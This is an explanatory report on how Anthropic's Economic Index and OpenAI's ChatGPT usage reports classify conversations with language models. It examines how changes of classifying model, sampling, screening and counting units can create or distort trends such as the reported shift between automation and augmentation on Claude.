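# How Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbot usage reports handled changes of method, and which reported trends survive them

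## What do these usage reports measure, and how can a change of method look like a change in behaviour?

In a chatbot usage report, an AI company counts what people ask its chatbot to do, including how much of the traffic is coding or schoolwork, and how often people hand over a whole task or work through it with the chatbot. Two companies publish these counts as a continuing series, Anthropic for Claude and OpenAI for ChatGPT. Because there are millions of conversations, a language model sorts them into categories, and the published percentages are tallies of its labels. A percentage may therefore change because people used the chatbot differently or because the company changed its sorting method.

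Anthropic launched its report series, the Economic Index, in February 2025 to understand AI's effects on labour markets over time, and promised to repeat the analyses and release the data (Anthropic, 2025). In the best-known result, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of conversations showed "augmentation", where Claude works alongside a person, and 43% showed "automation", where Claude does the task with little human involvement. Seven months later, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) reported that automation had passed augmentation for the first time. In January 2026, under the heading "Augmentation is again dominant on Claude.ai", Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation led automation by 52% to 45%. A PYMNTS news story, *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*,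 relies on those two figures. The most recent edition is Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

OpenAI's series began with *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that OpenAI economists wrote with David Deming of Harvard. It draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI continues the series with regular updates on a platform called OpenAI Signals, as its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* explains. OpenAI says it publishes this research because governments, employers and schools have to make decisions about AI and have mostly speculation and anecdotes to go on. The headline findings tend to concern the subject and purpose of conversations. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations,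 while programming is a small share. Chatterji and colleagues also found that non-work messages were growing faster than work messages.

### One conversation, from raw text to percentage

Suppose the owner of a plant nursery asks Claude to write an email to a supplier whose pots keep arriving cracked. Claude writes one. She answers "shorter, and less angry", Claude revises it, and she leaves. (The conversation is invented; the steps that follow are those of the first Economic Index paper.)

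Her conversation first has to be in the sample. For their main analyses, Handa and colleagues drew one million conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, with a sampling window of 16 to 23 December 2024. If she had written on Christmas Eve, or from a company account on the Team or Enterprise plan, her conversation would not be included. Anthropic's later reports label this December sample "January 2025".

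The sample then goes into Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built so that Anthropic could study conversations without people reading them (*Clio*, 2024). Clio works on attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model identifies others, such as what the user wants overall. In Clio's original form, the model writes a short summary of each conversation that leaves out private details, so the nursery owner's would read something like "the user wants an email complaining to a supplier about damaged goods". Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, groups neighbouring summaries into clusters, and discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description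 for each remaining cluster, again with instructions to omit anything private, and a final check deletes clusters whose descriptions still identify someone.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that free-text descriptions are poorly suited to formal guarantees such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal about any one person). They rely instead on the stacked filters and on tests. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data. They also tested accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew in advance, and Clio recovered the right high-level topic 94% of the time, against 5% for guessing. That is a good result for broad topics, but it has little bearing on finer judgements, such as whether a person was delegating or collaborating.

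Clio was meant for discovering categories nobody had thought of, but the Economic Index uses it with categories supplied beforehand. These come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which describes nearly 20,000 job tasks and links each to one or more occupations. Before the matching starts, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screens each conversation with the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes the screen easy to pass. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed were not for work, though most of those still resembled some occupational task, as when a person planning their own meals asks what a dietitian might ask.

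Once the nursery owner's conversation passes, Claude chooses one task for it. The full list of tasks is too long for a single prompt, so the researchers arranged it as a tree with 12 branches at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the bottom. Claude picks a top branch, then a middle branch within it, then a task, perhaps one about business correspondence. If O\*NET lists that task under four occupations, each receives a quarter of the conversation. Occupations are then added up into major groups, such as Office and Administrative Support. The largest group in the first report was Computer and Mathematical, with 37.2%, and the whole series uses this group's share as its measure of coding.

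Human reviewers checked 150 of these assignments and found the choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. The bottom level is harder partly because O\*NET contains near-duplicate tasks, such as diagnosing and resolving system problems and performing initial debugging. As a second check, Handa and colleagues repeated the analysis on a different sample from about the same weeks, matching whole Clio clusters to tasks instead of single conversations. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.95 for major occupational groups, but as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Claims about major groups are therefore much more reliable than claims about single tasks, and a new sorting method could easily move conversations between near-duplicate tasks even if people were asking Claude for the same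 things as before.

The final step applies a minimum count, so a task appears in the data only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts were assigned to it. This protects privacy and removes some noise, but it also affects any count of how many tasks or occupations AI has "reached", because more rare tasks will meet a fixed minimum in a larger sample.

### The five collaboration modes

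To produce the automation and augmentation figures, Anthropic gave Claude a separate instruction to classify the same conversations by the main way the person works with the AI. Claude chose from five options, which this report calls collaboration modes. The table gives the definitions and paraphrased examples from Handa and colleagues, with the shares Anthropic published at launch.

| Mode | Counts as | Definition | Example | First published share |
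|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The person delegates the whole task with minimal interaction | "Put this documentation into Markdown" | 27.8% |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The person mainly relays results from outside, such as error messages | A script fails, the user pastes the error, then the next error | 14.8% |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The person refines what the AI produces, over several rounds | A draft marketing plan, then a request for concrete metrics | 31.3% |
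| Learning | Augmentation | The person wants understanding more than a finished product | "How do neural networks work?" | 23.3% |
| Validation | Augmentation | The person has their own work checked | "Is the logic of my database query right?" | 2.8% |

The email to the pot supplier could fit two of these patterns. She delegated the whole task, and two short messages is arguably minimal interaction, which would make it directive. But she also refined the output, which would make it task iteration. Sensible people could disagree about which applies, and the choice determines whether her conversation counts as automation or augmentation. The prompt tells Claude to choose the most frequent pattern and to use "None" liberally when in doubt, but these instructions can't settle a case like hers.

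The label also describes only the transcript. If she rewrote the email by hand before sending it, the work was more collaborative than the conversation shows. Handa and colleagues say the true share of augmentation may therefore be higher.

### What can change between two reports

In this report, a classifier is a language model together with a fixed prompt that assigns each conversation to a category. The language model, called the classifying model, need not be the one the user was talking to. Replacing it can change the numbers even if the prompt stays the same, because one model may label "shorter, and less angry" a refinement and another may label it a trivial follow-up. Rewording the prompt can also change the numbers. If Anthropic dropped the advice to use "None" liberally, many doubtful conversations would be assigned to other categories, and there is no reason to expect them to split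 in the same proportions as the clear ones.

A change of categories is different because it alters what is counted. Any conversation assigned to a new sixth collaboration mode would otherwise have gone to one of the first five or to "None", so adding the mode lowers some of the old shares.

A change in the sample can change the results even when the way conversations are sorted stays the same. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) mentions a rise in signups from around February that brought in more casual users. If new users ask for recipes and existing users code as much as before, the coding share drops. Claude's traffic has changed, but no individual's habits have, so it would be wrong to conclude that programmers are losing interest. The sampling window can also affect the results, since a week in December and a week in term time contain different amounts of homework.

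A reported share also depends on the denominator, the total by which a company divides. The five shares in the table add up to 100%. When Anthropic reported the January 2025 figures again a year later, they were 56% augmentation and 41% automation, which leaves 3%. Most likely, the total now included the "None" conversations, since 41 out of 97 is 42.3%, close to the 43% in the original headline. The effect is small here, but it would be large if a company switched from counting conversations to counting messages, because people who have long exchanges would then count for far more than people who ask a single question.

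### How errors in sorting turn into a trend

A little algebra shows how much damage a new classifier can do. Take any yes-or-no category, say automation. Let *p* be the true share of conversations that belong in it, where "true" means the label a careful human reader would choose. Let *t* be the rate at which the classifier catches true cases, and *f* the rate at which it raises a false alarm on conversations that do not belong. Then

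observed share = *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The first term is the true cases the classifier finds, and the second is the other conversations it includes by mistake. Suppose the true share stays at 40% while the company replaces its old classifier (*t* = 0.85, *f* = 0.10) with a new one (*t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.16). The results per 1,000 conversations are as follows.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
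|---|---|---|
| True cases of automation | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, caught | 340 | 360 |
| Of these, missed | 60 | 40 |
| False alarms among the other 600 | 60 | 96 |
| Observed share | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Labels that are correct overall | 88.0% | 86.4% |

Automation appears to have risen by 5.6 percentage points, although users' behaviour has not changed. The old classifier mislabels 120 of every 1,000 conversations but still gets the right share, because its misses and false alarms cancel out. The new classifier misses fewer cases of automation, but the false alarms it adds outnumber the misses it avoids.

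In the last row of the table, the two classifiers differ by only 1.6 points in overall accuracy. A hand check of 150 conversations, the size that Handa and colleagues used, could not detect that difference, because its margin is about five points either way. For the collaboration modes, the reviewers agreed with 90.7% of the labels, but *t* and *f* cannot be calculated separately from that figure alone. If the remaining 9.3% of labels were wrong, the automation share could be off by as much as 9.3 points if the errors all leaned the same way, or not at all if they balanced or merely confused directive with feedback loop, both of which count as automation. The 150 conversations also came from users who had submitted feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary traffic.

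The invented numbers are plausible. Appel and colleagues used two versions of Claude to classify the same August 2025 conversations, and one labelled 45% of them as automation while the other labelled 49%.

Keeping one classifier throughout makes the trend easier to trust, even though the classifier still makes errors. If *t* and *f* are fixed, every point of true change moves the observed share by *t* − *f* points. With the old classifier above, a real rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 7.5, which is in the right direction but too small. However, *t* and *f* may drift if conversations become longer or harder to judge.

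This problem has little to do with sampling error, the uncertainty familiar from opinion polls. Sampling error arises because a company looks at only some conversations, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a share near 50% in a random sample of one million conversations, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000), or about 0.1 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such samples, it is about 0.14 points. The spurious rise of 5.6 points is some forty times that margin, so it is statistically significant. A significance test can show that the two sets of labels differ by more than chance, but not whether the people or the classifier caused the difference. Ten million more conversations would not help, because the same classifier would make the same mistakes on all of them.

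A company can measure the effect of a new classifier with a parallel run, in which it sorts the same set of conversations with both the old and the new classifier. The behaviour in that set is fixed, so any difference in a category's share comes from the change of classifier. Readers who know the size of that difference can subtract it before comparing one report with the next.

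## What did Anthropic change from one report to the next, and where did it say so?

Across its first six reports, Anthropic changed the classifying model at least three times, stopped screening out conversations unrelated to work, began counting API traffic, and finally rebuilt its sampling. It disclosed most of these changes, in places ranging from the opening page of a report to a footnote on a sentence about something else. It has published figures from only one parallel run of old and new methods, on the August 2025 sample.

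The series began in February 2025 with the paper by Handa and colleagues. About six weeks later, Anthropic (2025) published a web post on usage after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and longer reports followed in September 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. In the table, "body" means a report's main text, excluding its notes and the separate appendices to the two latest reports. The first-party API is the programming interface through which firms and software tools send requests to Claude, and an API record is one prompt with its response.

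| Report | Sampling window | Sample and products | Unit counted | Classifying model | Changes to prompts or categories | Where Anthropic stated the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Handa and colleagues | 16–23 December 2024 (main analyses) | 1 million from Claude.ai Free and Pro | Conversation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Haiku for the work screen | First use of the O\*NET tree and the five collaboration modes | Paper and its appendices; the March 2025 appendix identifies 3.5 Sonnet |
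| March 2025, Anthropic | 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 million from Free and Pro | Conversation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Work screen dropped; 630 request clusters added | Appendix (model, screen); main text (clusters) |
| September 2025, Appel and colleagues | 4–11 August 2025 | 1 million from Free and Pro; 1 million from the API | Conversation; API record | Claude Sonnet 4 | Breakdowns by country and US state added | Footnote (model); introduction (API, geography) |
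| January 2026, Appel and colleagues | 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million from Free, Pro and Max; 1 million from the API | Conversation; API record | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nine new classifiers for the primitives | Footnotes (model, plans); introduction and second chapter (classifiers); online appendix (full prompts) |
| March 2026, Anthropic | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million from Claude.ai; 1 million from the API | Conversation; API record | Not named in the body | None announced in the body | Body (effect of Claude Code on API counts) |
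| June 2026, Anthropic | Continuous, including April and May 2026 | A slice of every day's traffic; total not given in the body | Conversation or session, depending on the product | Not named in the body | New classifier for the output of each conversation | Introduction; separate appendix for further changes |

### The model that does the sorting

In their methods section, Handa and colleagues call the classifying model only "Claude." Anthropic's March 2025 appendix says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet wherever it had been used before, but doesn't list those uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost certainly the model used to choose the O\*NET task and collaboration mode, since the only other model known to have been used in the first report is the small one that did the screening.

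Anthropic switched because the newer model scored better on the internal benchmarks it uses to check Clio, though it did not publish the scores. Better accuracy is a sensible reason to replace a classifier, but a more accurate model can still change a reported share if the old model's errors happened to cancel out.

The model that classifies the conversations has tended to change along with the assistant people were talking to. Most of the March 2025 conversations were with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also classified the sample. Anthropic describes the November 2025 conversations as predominantly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which classified that sample too. This makes the reports hard to read as a series. If people appear to delegate more after a new model comes out, they may be trusting a better assistant with more, or the new classifier may be labeling similar transcripts differently. Only running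 the old and new classifiers on the same conversations can separate these explanations.

The September 2025 report contains such a run. In the introduction, Appel and colleagues say that directive conversations jumped from 27% to 39%, but they don't mention the model that classified them. They disclose the move from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 in the fourth footnote of the first chapter, attached to a sentence speculating that users' growing confidence is a form of learning-by-doing. They acknowledge there that the move "complicates direct comparison", and report that they sorted the August sample again with Sonnet 3.7 and still found a significant rise, though to a level below 39%. They also checked that the rise appeared across many occupational categories.

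This rerun joins the August sample to the March one. It doesn't reach the first sample, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had sorted, and the 27% comes from that first sample. So the headline comparison crosses two changes of model and the published check covers one of them. (The March report found the overall balance of automation and augmentation unchanged, which is mildly reassuring about the other, but real behaviour could have moved one way and the classifier the other.)

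In the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues again disclose the change in a footnote. They say that they used Sonnet 4.5 instead of the previous report's Sonnet 4, and that they had earlier found the effects of such changes "tend to be modest". They do not report rerunning the November conversations with Sonnet 4. The new model affects the comparison showing that the directive share fell from August to November, but the footnote is attached to the sentence before, which describes the share's rise up to August. Another footnote records that the share of Claude.ai conversations fitting neither automation nor augmentation fell from 3.9% to 3.0%. This drop could come from users, or from a model slightly less likely to answer "None".

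The March and June 2026 reports no longer name the classifying model in their main text. Readers therefore can't tell from that text whether the same model classified the November and February samples, which the March report compares throughout its first chapter. The report says the changes in its main primitives are statistically significant, most of them at the 0.1% level. Those tests account for sampling noise but can't show whether a change of classifier contributed to the differences.

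### Which conversations get in

In March 2025, Anthropic stopped using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen conversations for a possible occupational task. From then on, it removed only conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged. It wanted to keep more data for a new "bottom-up" taxonomy, in which Clio builds categories from the conversations themselves, such as help with household plumbing or with time zones in code. Anthropic says the two filters gave similar results, but again gives no figures.

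Dropping the screen adds conversations that don't resemble any job to the total used to calculate every share. These conversations are unlikely to split among the collaboration modes in the same way as the rest. In the same report, the learning mode rose from about 23% to about 28%. People may well have been asking for more explanations, but some of the rise could also come from casual questions that the old screen would have removed. The published figures don't show how much of the rise came from dropping the screen.

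Anthropic never announced in later reports that it had brought back the screen for non-work chat, and the details suggest that it didn't. Appel and colleagues drew the August 2025 sample from all conversations not flagged as possible safety violations. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues based their overall averages on 999,875 of the one million Claude.ai conversations, so they can't have screened out non-work chat after sampling. The screen therefore probably caused only one break, between the first report and the second.

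The list of tasks may also have changed a little at the same point. Handa and colleagues had 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the lowest level of their task hierarchy, while Anthropic's March 2025 post says that Clio maps each conversation to one of 17,000. The post doesn't explain the difference, which could come from loose rounding or from merging tasks with duplicate wording. It hardly matters for a major occupational group's share, but a shorter list would matter quite a lot for claims about how many tasks people use Claude for.

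The plans included have changed too. The first three reports used conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. The January 2026 sample also includes Max, the subscription above Pro for heavy users. Appel and colleagues list the three plans in the chapter's first footnote but don't say that Max is new, so readers would notice the change only by comparing the footnote with the September report. How much Max users affect the figures depends on how many conversations they contribute, which the footnote doesn't include.

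For the API, the September report describes a random sample from a pool of customers who made up roughly half of first-party API usage. The January report describes one million transcripts from first-party API traffic and doesn't mention a pool. Anthropic may have widened the pool or just stopped describing it. One firm's heavy use of a single automated task can change an API share by itself, so which firms are in the pool is part of the method.

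Anthropic made its largest change in coverage in June 2026, and this time it explained the change in the report's introduction. It said that much of Claude's work now happens in long sessions, in which the model carries out many steps with little supervision, and that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use it. The report therefore combines ordinary chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude works through longer tasks on its own, into one group called "Claude conversations". Claude Code, the equivalent for programmers, and the API appear separately in several comparisons. "Claude conversations" is therefore a different population from the Claude.ai samples of 2025, although the names sound interchangeable.

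Anthropic also replaced its one-off samples with continuous sampling of part of each day's traffic, which allows hourly figures. It says each previous report drew on a seven-day sample, but the March 2025 report used 11 days of data.

With the change of format, the June report also dropped the chapter on how usage had changed since earlier samples, which the September, January and March reports each had. Its chapters cover daily rhythms, outputs and a survey of users.

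### What counts as one

Each Claude.ai conversation counts once, however many messages it has. In the API data, the unit is a single prompt-and-response pair, which may come from the middle of a longer exchange. Appel and colleagues explain that they can analyse only isolated pairs because nothing links an API request to the exchanges before it.

This particularly affects the collaboration modes. Task iteration and feedback loops unfold over several turns, so a classifier given only one request and one answer is less likely to recognise either and more likely to label the exchange directive. Appel and colleagues found that 64% of API records in November were directive, against 32% of Claude.ai conversations. Much of that gap must be real, because firms do use the API to run tasks unattended, but counting single exchanges also favours the directive label.

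What an API record represents can also change while its definition stays the same. By February 2026, Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. Anthropic explains in the body of the March report that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's method labels as distinct tasks. One programmer's request to repair a program might therefore enter the data as several records, one for reading the code, another for finding the fault, and another for the repair. Anthropic uses this to explain why API usage stayed about as concentrated in a few tasks as before, despite the influx of coding. The splitting also affects any count of coding in the API, since work that an agent divides into many calls counts for more than work sent in one.

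The June 2026 report adds another unit of analysis, the individual user. Anthropic launched a user survey in April and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, left out anyone with fewer than five, and calculated the share of each person's sessions that were automated. "Automation share" in this part of the report therefore describes a person, and someone with 20 sessions counts as much as someone with 2,000. In the earlier reports, the heavier user would have counted for far more. The survey figures are useful for comparing kinds of users, but they can't be used to continue the automation trend from those reports.

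### Where a feedback loop ends and task iteration begins

The boundary between feedback loop and task iteration affects the headline split between automation and augmentation more than any other boundary between the five modes. Both modes involve several rounds of exchange, but Anthropic counts the first as automation and the second as augmentation. Its published descriptions of the two have changed.

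| Report | Feedback loop (automation) | Task iteration (augmentation) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The person mainly relays results from outside, such as error messages | The person refines what the AI produces, over several rounds |
| March 2025 | Debugging errors, given as an example of automation | Person and model write something together |
| September 2025 and January 2026 | "Users automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed" | "Users iterate on tasks collaboratively with Claude" |
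| June 2026 | Example: asking Claude to edit an email, then to make it more casual | No separate definition in the body |

The first version's test is where the new information comes from. A person who pastes in an error message is relaying the computer's output to Claude and adds little of their own, while a person who asks for concrete metrics in a marketing plan is supplying a judgement. The distinction isn't perfect, but two readers could apply it and mostly agree.

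Appel and colleagues used the same wording in September and January, and it leaves out the outside source of feedback. Feedback "as needed" could be an error message or the user's preference. Only the word "collaboratively" then separates the two modes, and whether a conversation is collaborative is close to what the classifier is supposed to decide.

By June, Anthropic's published example of automation is a feedback loop about taste, in which a user asks for an edit to an email and then says "make it more casual". The nursery owner in the previous section did almost exactly this when she asked for her email to be "shorter, and less angry". Her conversation was a borderline case under the February 2025 definitions but is automation by the June example.

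Perhaps someone chose a poor illustration and the instructions given to Claude had not changed. Earlier results give this some support, at least up to November 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic found that task iteration was most common in the work of copywriters and editors, at about 58% of their conversations. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues listed "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" among the prominent words in tasks and requests with a lot of task iteration. The classifier was still counting much of the editing as augmentation, however the one-line definitions were worded.

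The other possibility is that the boundary moved in or before the June report, and the example reflects how Claude now sorts such conversations. At launch, task iteration made up 31.3% of conversations. If Claude classified one in five of those as feedback loop under a new instruction, about 6 points would move from augmentation to automation. The original split of 57 to 43 would become roughly 51 to 49 without any change in how people used Claude.

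The exact prompts would show whether the classifier changed. Handa and colleagues printed theirs, but the lines in the later reports are summaries for readers, and a summary can change while the prompt stays the same, or the reverse. The change in wording is a reason to be cautious about the June figures, but it doesn't prove that the classifier changed.

### How Anthropic tested the January 2026 classifiers

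The January 2026 report added measures that Anthropic calls primitives, which are simple facts about a conversation that researchers can combine. Nine classifiers measure five dimensions. Three classifiers cover task complexity: how long the task would take a person alone, how long it would take with Claude, and whether the conversation contains several tasks. Three cover skill: whether the person could have done the task without Claude, and the years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response. The other three dimensions have one classifier each: the use case (work, coursework or personal), how much autonomy Claude has, and whether Claude succeeded.

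The word "autonomy" refers to different measurements in the September and January reports. In September, Appel and colleagues reported the rise in directive conversations under a heading about users entrusting Claude with more autonomy. In January, they scored autonomy separately, from 1 to 5, by how much Claude decides for itself. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because the person hands over the whole job, but it scores low on autonomy because there is little to decide.

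Appel and colleagues took the two time estimates, slightly modified, from earlier work on productivity. For the new classifiers, they wrote and tested several candidate measures of each concept. For Claude.ai, they compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, which Anthropic had permission to read because users had submitted them with feedback. For the API, they used a mixture of internal and synthetic data. They revised or discarded the candidates that did badly. A simple question sometimes matched human ratings better than an elaborate one, as with task success. They also tested each classifier with and without asking Claude to reason step by step, and kept the reasoning only for the two time estimates and autonomy, where it helped substantially.

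Appel and colleagues acknowledge that neither test set fully represents real traffic. The chapter doesn't give the number of transcripts or the rate of agreement, so it tells readers less about the tests than the first paper, which reported percentages of agreement for 150 conversations. The full prompts are an improvement, however, because they are in an online appendix where anyone can read exactly what Claude had to decide.

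Appel and colleagues set a standard of "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually go with more of the thing measured, even if the score itself is off. For instance, prompts that need more years of education to understand should tend to come from more complex tasks. Two outside comparisons support the measures' directional accuracy. Claude's time estimates correlate with the actual time people spent on software engineering tasks, and its education estimates are higher for occupations in which more workers hold a bachelor's degree, according to US government data. Appel and colleagues say that none of the measures should count as exact, and that Claude may underestimate the education many tasks need.

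Directional accuracy is enough for ranking tasks or countries within one sample. It is a weaker basis for comparing two reports, as the formula from the previous section shows. Suppose personal use truly makes up 35% of conversations in two successive samples. One classifier catches 90% of the personal conversations and wrongly adds 6% of the others, so it reports 35%. Another catches 95% and wrongly adds 14%, so it reports 42%. Both would give a higher figure to a sample with more personal use, and both would pass a test of direction. (The rates are invented.)

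The example matches a change Anthropic reported, a rise in personal use from 35% in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Anthropic offers plausible reasons, including an influx of casual users and students on winter break, and the rise may be entirely real. But the January validation can support it only if the same model and prompt classified both samples.

The newest classifier, from June 2026, labels the main thing Claude produces in a conversation, which Anthropic calls an artifact. It assigns one of more than 30 categories, such as explanations, reports and recipes. Anthropic found an artifact in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, and explanations were the most common kind at 17%. A separate appendix lists all the categories, and the body of the report doesn't describe any comparison with human labels. No earlier report used this classifier, so it doesn't affect any trend yet.

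### How the public data changed shape

Anthropic releases data with its reports on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, and a change in the layout of that data can also break a comparison. The March 2025 folder of Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) is the easiest to use. It has separate small files of collaboration-mode shares for the first and second reports, a similar pair for the share of each O\*NET task, and a notebook of code for reproducing the report's results. Anthropic doesn't mention sorting the December conversations again, so each file presumably reflects the classifier used for its own report. Subtracting one from the other would then mix the change in behaviour with the change of model and screen.

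The September 2025 release is structured differently, with a raw file of counts and percentages, broken down by place and type of measurement, and an "enriched" file of quantities calculated from it. The percentages for automation and augmentation are among the calculated quantities, so anyone working from the raw file has to add up the modes and decide how to treat "None". The dataset's front page lists raw Claude.ai data, raw API data and enriched Claude.ai data for that release, but no separate table for the rerun with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic dates the API file 4 to 11 August in the file name, but gives only the month in the report.

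Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), for the January release, describes a long table in which each row gives a single value for one measurement in one place. To compare the global share of directive conversations with that of March 2025, a researcher has to pick out the right rows and check them against the earlier release's small summary files. The January release also adds the primitives and, for the first time, regional breakdowns outside the United States. From June 2026 the figures are monthly, and they combine chat and Cowork but report the API separately. A researcher who extends the older series with them is joining single weeks of Claude.ai traffic to whole months of traffic from a broader group of products.

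## Did automation overtake augmentation on Claude in 2025, and then fall back?

Automation probably rose on Claude.ai by about 3 percentage points between March and August 2025. Whether it overtook augmentation depends on which Claude model classifies the conversations. The later fall could reflect a change in how people used Claude, another change of classifying model, or both. Anthropic hasn't reported running the old and new models on the same conversations, which would separate the two effects.

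The table lists the published shares and the model that did the sorting. A tilde marks a figure calculated from published ones, and a dash means Anthropic's main text has no figure.

| Sample | Classifying model | Directive | Automation | Augmentation | Neither | Automation, leaving out "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 41% | 56% | ~3% | 43% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | ~42% | ~55% | – | ~43% |
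| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 49% | ~47% | 3.9% | ~51% |
| August 2025, sorted again | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 45% | ~51% | – | ~47% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 45% | 52% | 3.0% | ~46% |
| February 2026 | Not named in the body | – | 44% | 53% | ~3% | ~45% |

In the main text of its March 2026 report, Anthropic says only that augmentation rose slightly, with small gains in validation and learning. The February percentages come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), outside notes on the report. The news site PPC Land also puts augmentation at 53%. Outsiders follow these samples as one series. Stacked Stories, for instance, describes a dashboard that tracks the split across all five data releases up to March 2026.

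### Why the first sample has two automation figures

Handa and colleagues first reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation. Anthropic later republished these figures as 41% and 56%, most likely because the later total includes the conversations labelled "None".

This explanation fits all the figures. If 3% of the conversations were labelled "None", multiplying the launch shares by 0.97 turns 42.6% automation into 41.3%, 57.4% augmentation into 55.7%, and 27.8% directive use into 27.0%. These round to the 41%, 56% and 27% in the later reports. Anthropic wouldn't have needed to sort the December conversations again to get them.

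The March 2025 figure needs the same adjustment. Anthropic wrote at the time that augmentation was "still" 57% of usage, repeating the number from the first paper, so it was presumably leaving out the "None" conversations again. That makes automation 43% of the classified conversations, or about 42% of all conversations if 3% or 4% were unclassified. The file of mode shares that Anthropic released for this sample should give more precise percentages.

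Augmentation's share held steady at 57%, but its makeup changed. Learning rose by about 5 points, so task iteration and validation together must have fallen by about 5.

Both ways of calculating the share are still in use. According to the copy of the data documentation on Baselight, the automation percentage in Anthropic's released data is a share of "classifiable" conversations only, while the percentages for the separate modes are shares of all conversations. Poleg's *AI at Work* also divides automation by automation plus augmentation. Either method is fine if used throughout, but comparing the first paper's 43% with the September report's 49% mixes the two and gives a rise of 6 points, when either method used consistently gives 8.

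### The August conversations, sorted twice

In their parallel run on the August sample, Appel and colleagues got 49% automation with Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used for the March sample. The rise since March therefore splits in two:

- reported rise: 49 − 42 = 7 points
- rise with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorting both samples: 45 − 42 = 3 points
- classifier effect on the August sample: 49 − 45 = 4 points

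So about 4 of the 7 points came from changing the classifier model. Because the inputs are rounded, that effect could be from 3 to 5 points, and the part that remains with the model held fixed could be from about 2 to nearly 5.

Anthropic hasn't reported running the test in the other direction, sorting the March conversations with Sonnet 4. The split might come out differently if it did, because the gap between two models' results depends on how many conversations in the sample are of the kind they classify differently.

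Suppose they disagree only about cases like the nursery owner's email, where someone asks for a draft and then one small revision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calls all of these augmentation, and Sonnet 4 calls half of them automation. To produce a 4-point gap in August, such cases would have to be 8% of conversations. The result Sonnet 4 would have given for March then depends on how common they were in March. (The percentages of borderline cases are invented.)

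| | March | August | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both samples | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
| Sonnet 4 on both, if borderline cases were 4% of the March sample | 44% | 49% | 5 points |
| Sonnet 4 on both, if they were 8% | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
| Sonnet 4 on both, if they were 12% | 48% | 49% | 1 point |

People changed their habits more than the published rerun suggests if borderline cases were rare in March, but hardly at all if such cases were common. The 3-point estimate is the best available because it is the only one based on a rerun, but it measures the change using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classifications.

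The headline was about directive use, but the rerun's 45% and 49% are for automation as a whole. Appel and colleagues don't say how much of the rise in directive use from 27% to 39% remained with the older model.

Between January and August, directive use rose by 12 points but automation rose by only 8, so feedback loops, the other automation mode, must have fallen by about 4 points, from 14% to 10%. That could reflect a real change in how people write code. Handa and colleagues found that nearly all feedback loops were about coding and debugging, and Appel and colleagues found that debugging tasks fell from 16.1% to 13.3% of conversations over the same months. But Sonnet 4 might also have labelled some exchanges directive that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have called feedback loops. Since both modes count as automation, that kind of disagreement wouldn't change the automation totals of 45% and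 49%.

### What the check on task mix can show

Because directive use rose across many occupations, Appel and colleagues concluded that people had changed how they interact with Claude and weren't just bringing it different work. People usually hand over translations whole, for example, so an influx of translations would have raised automation even if everyone handled each kind of task as before.

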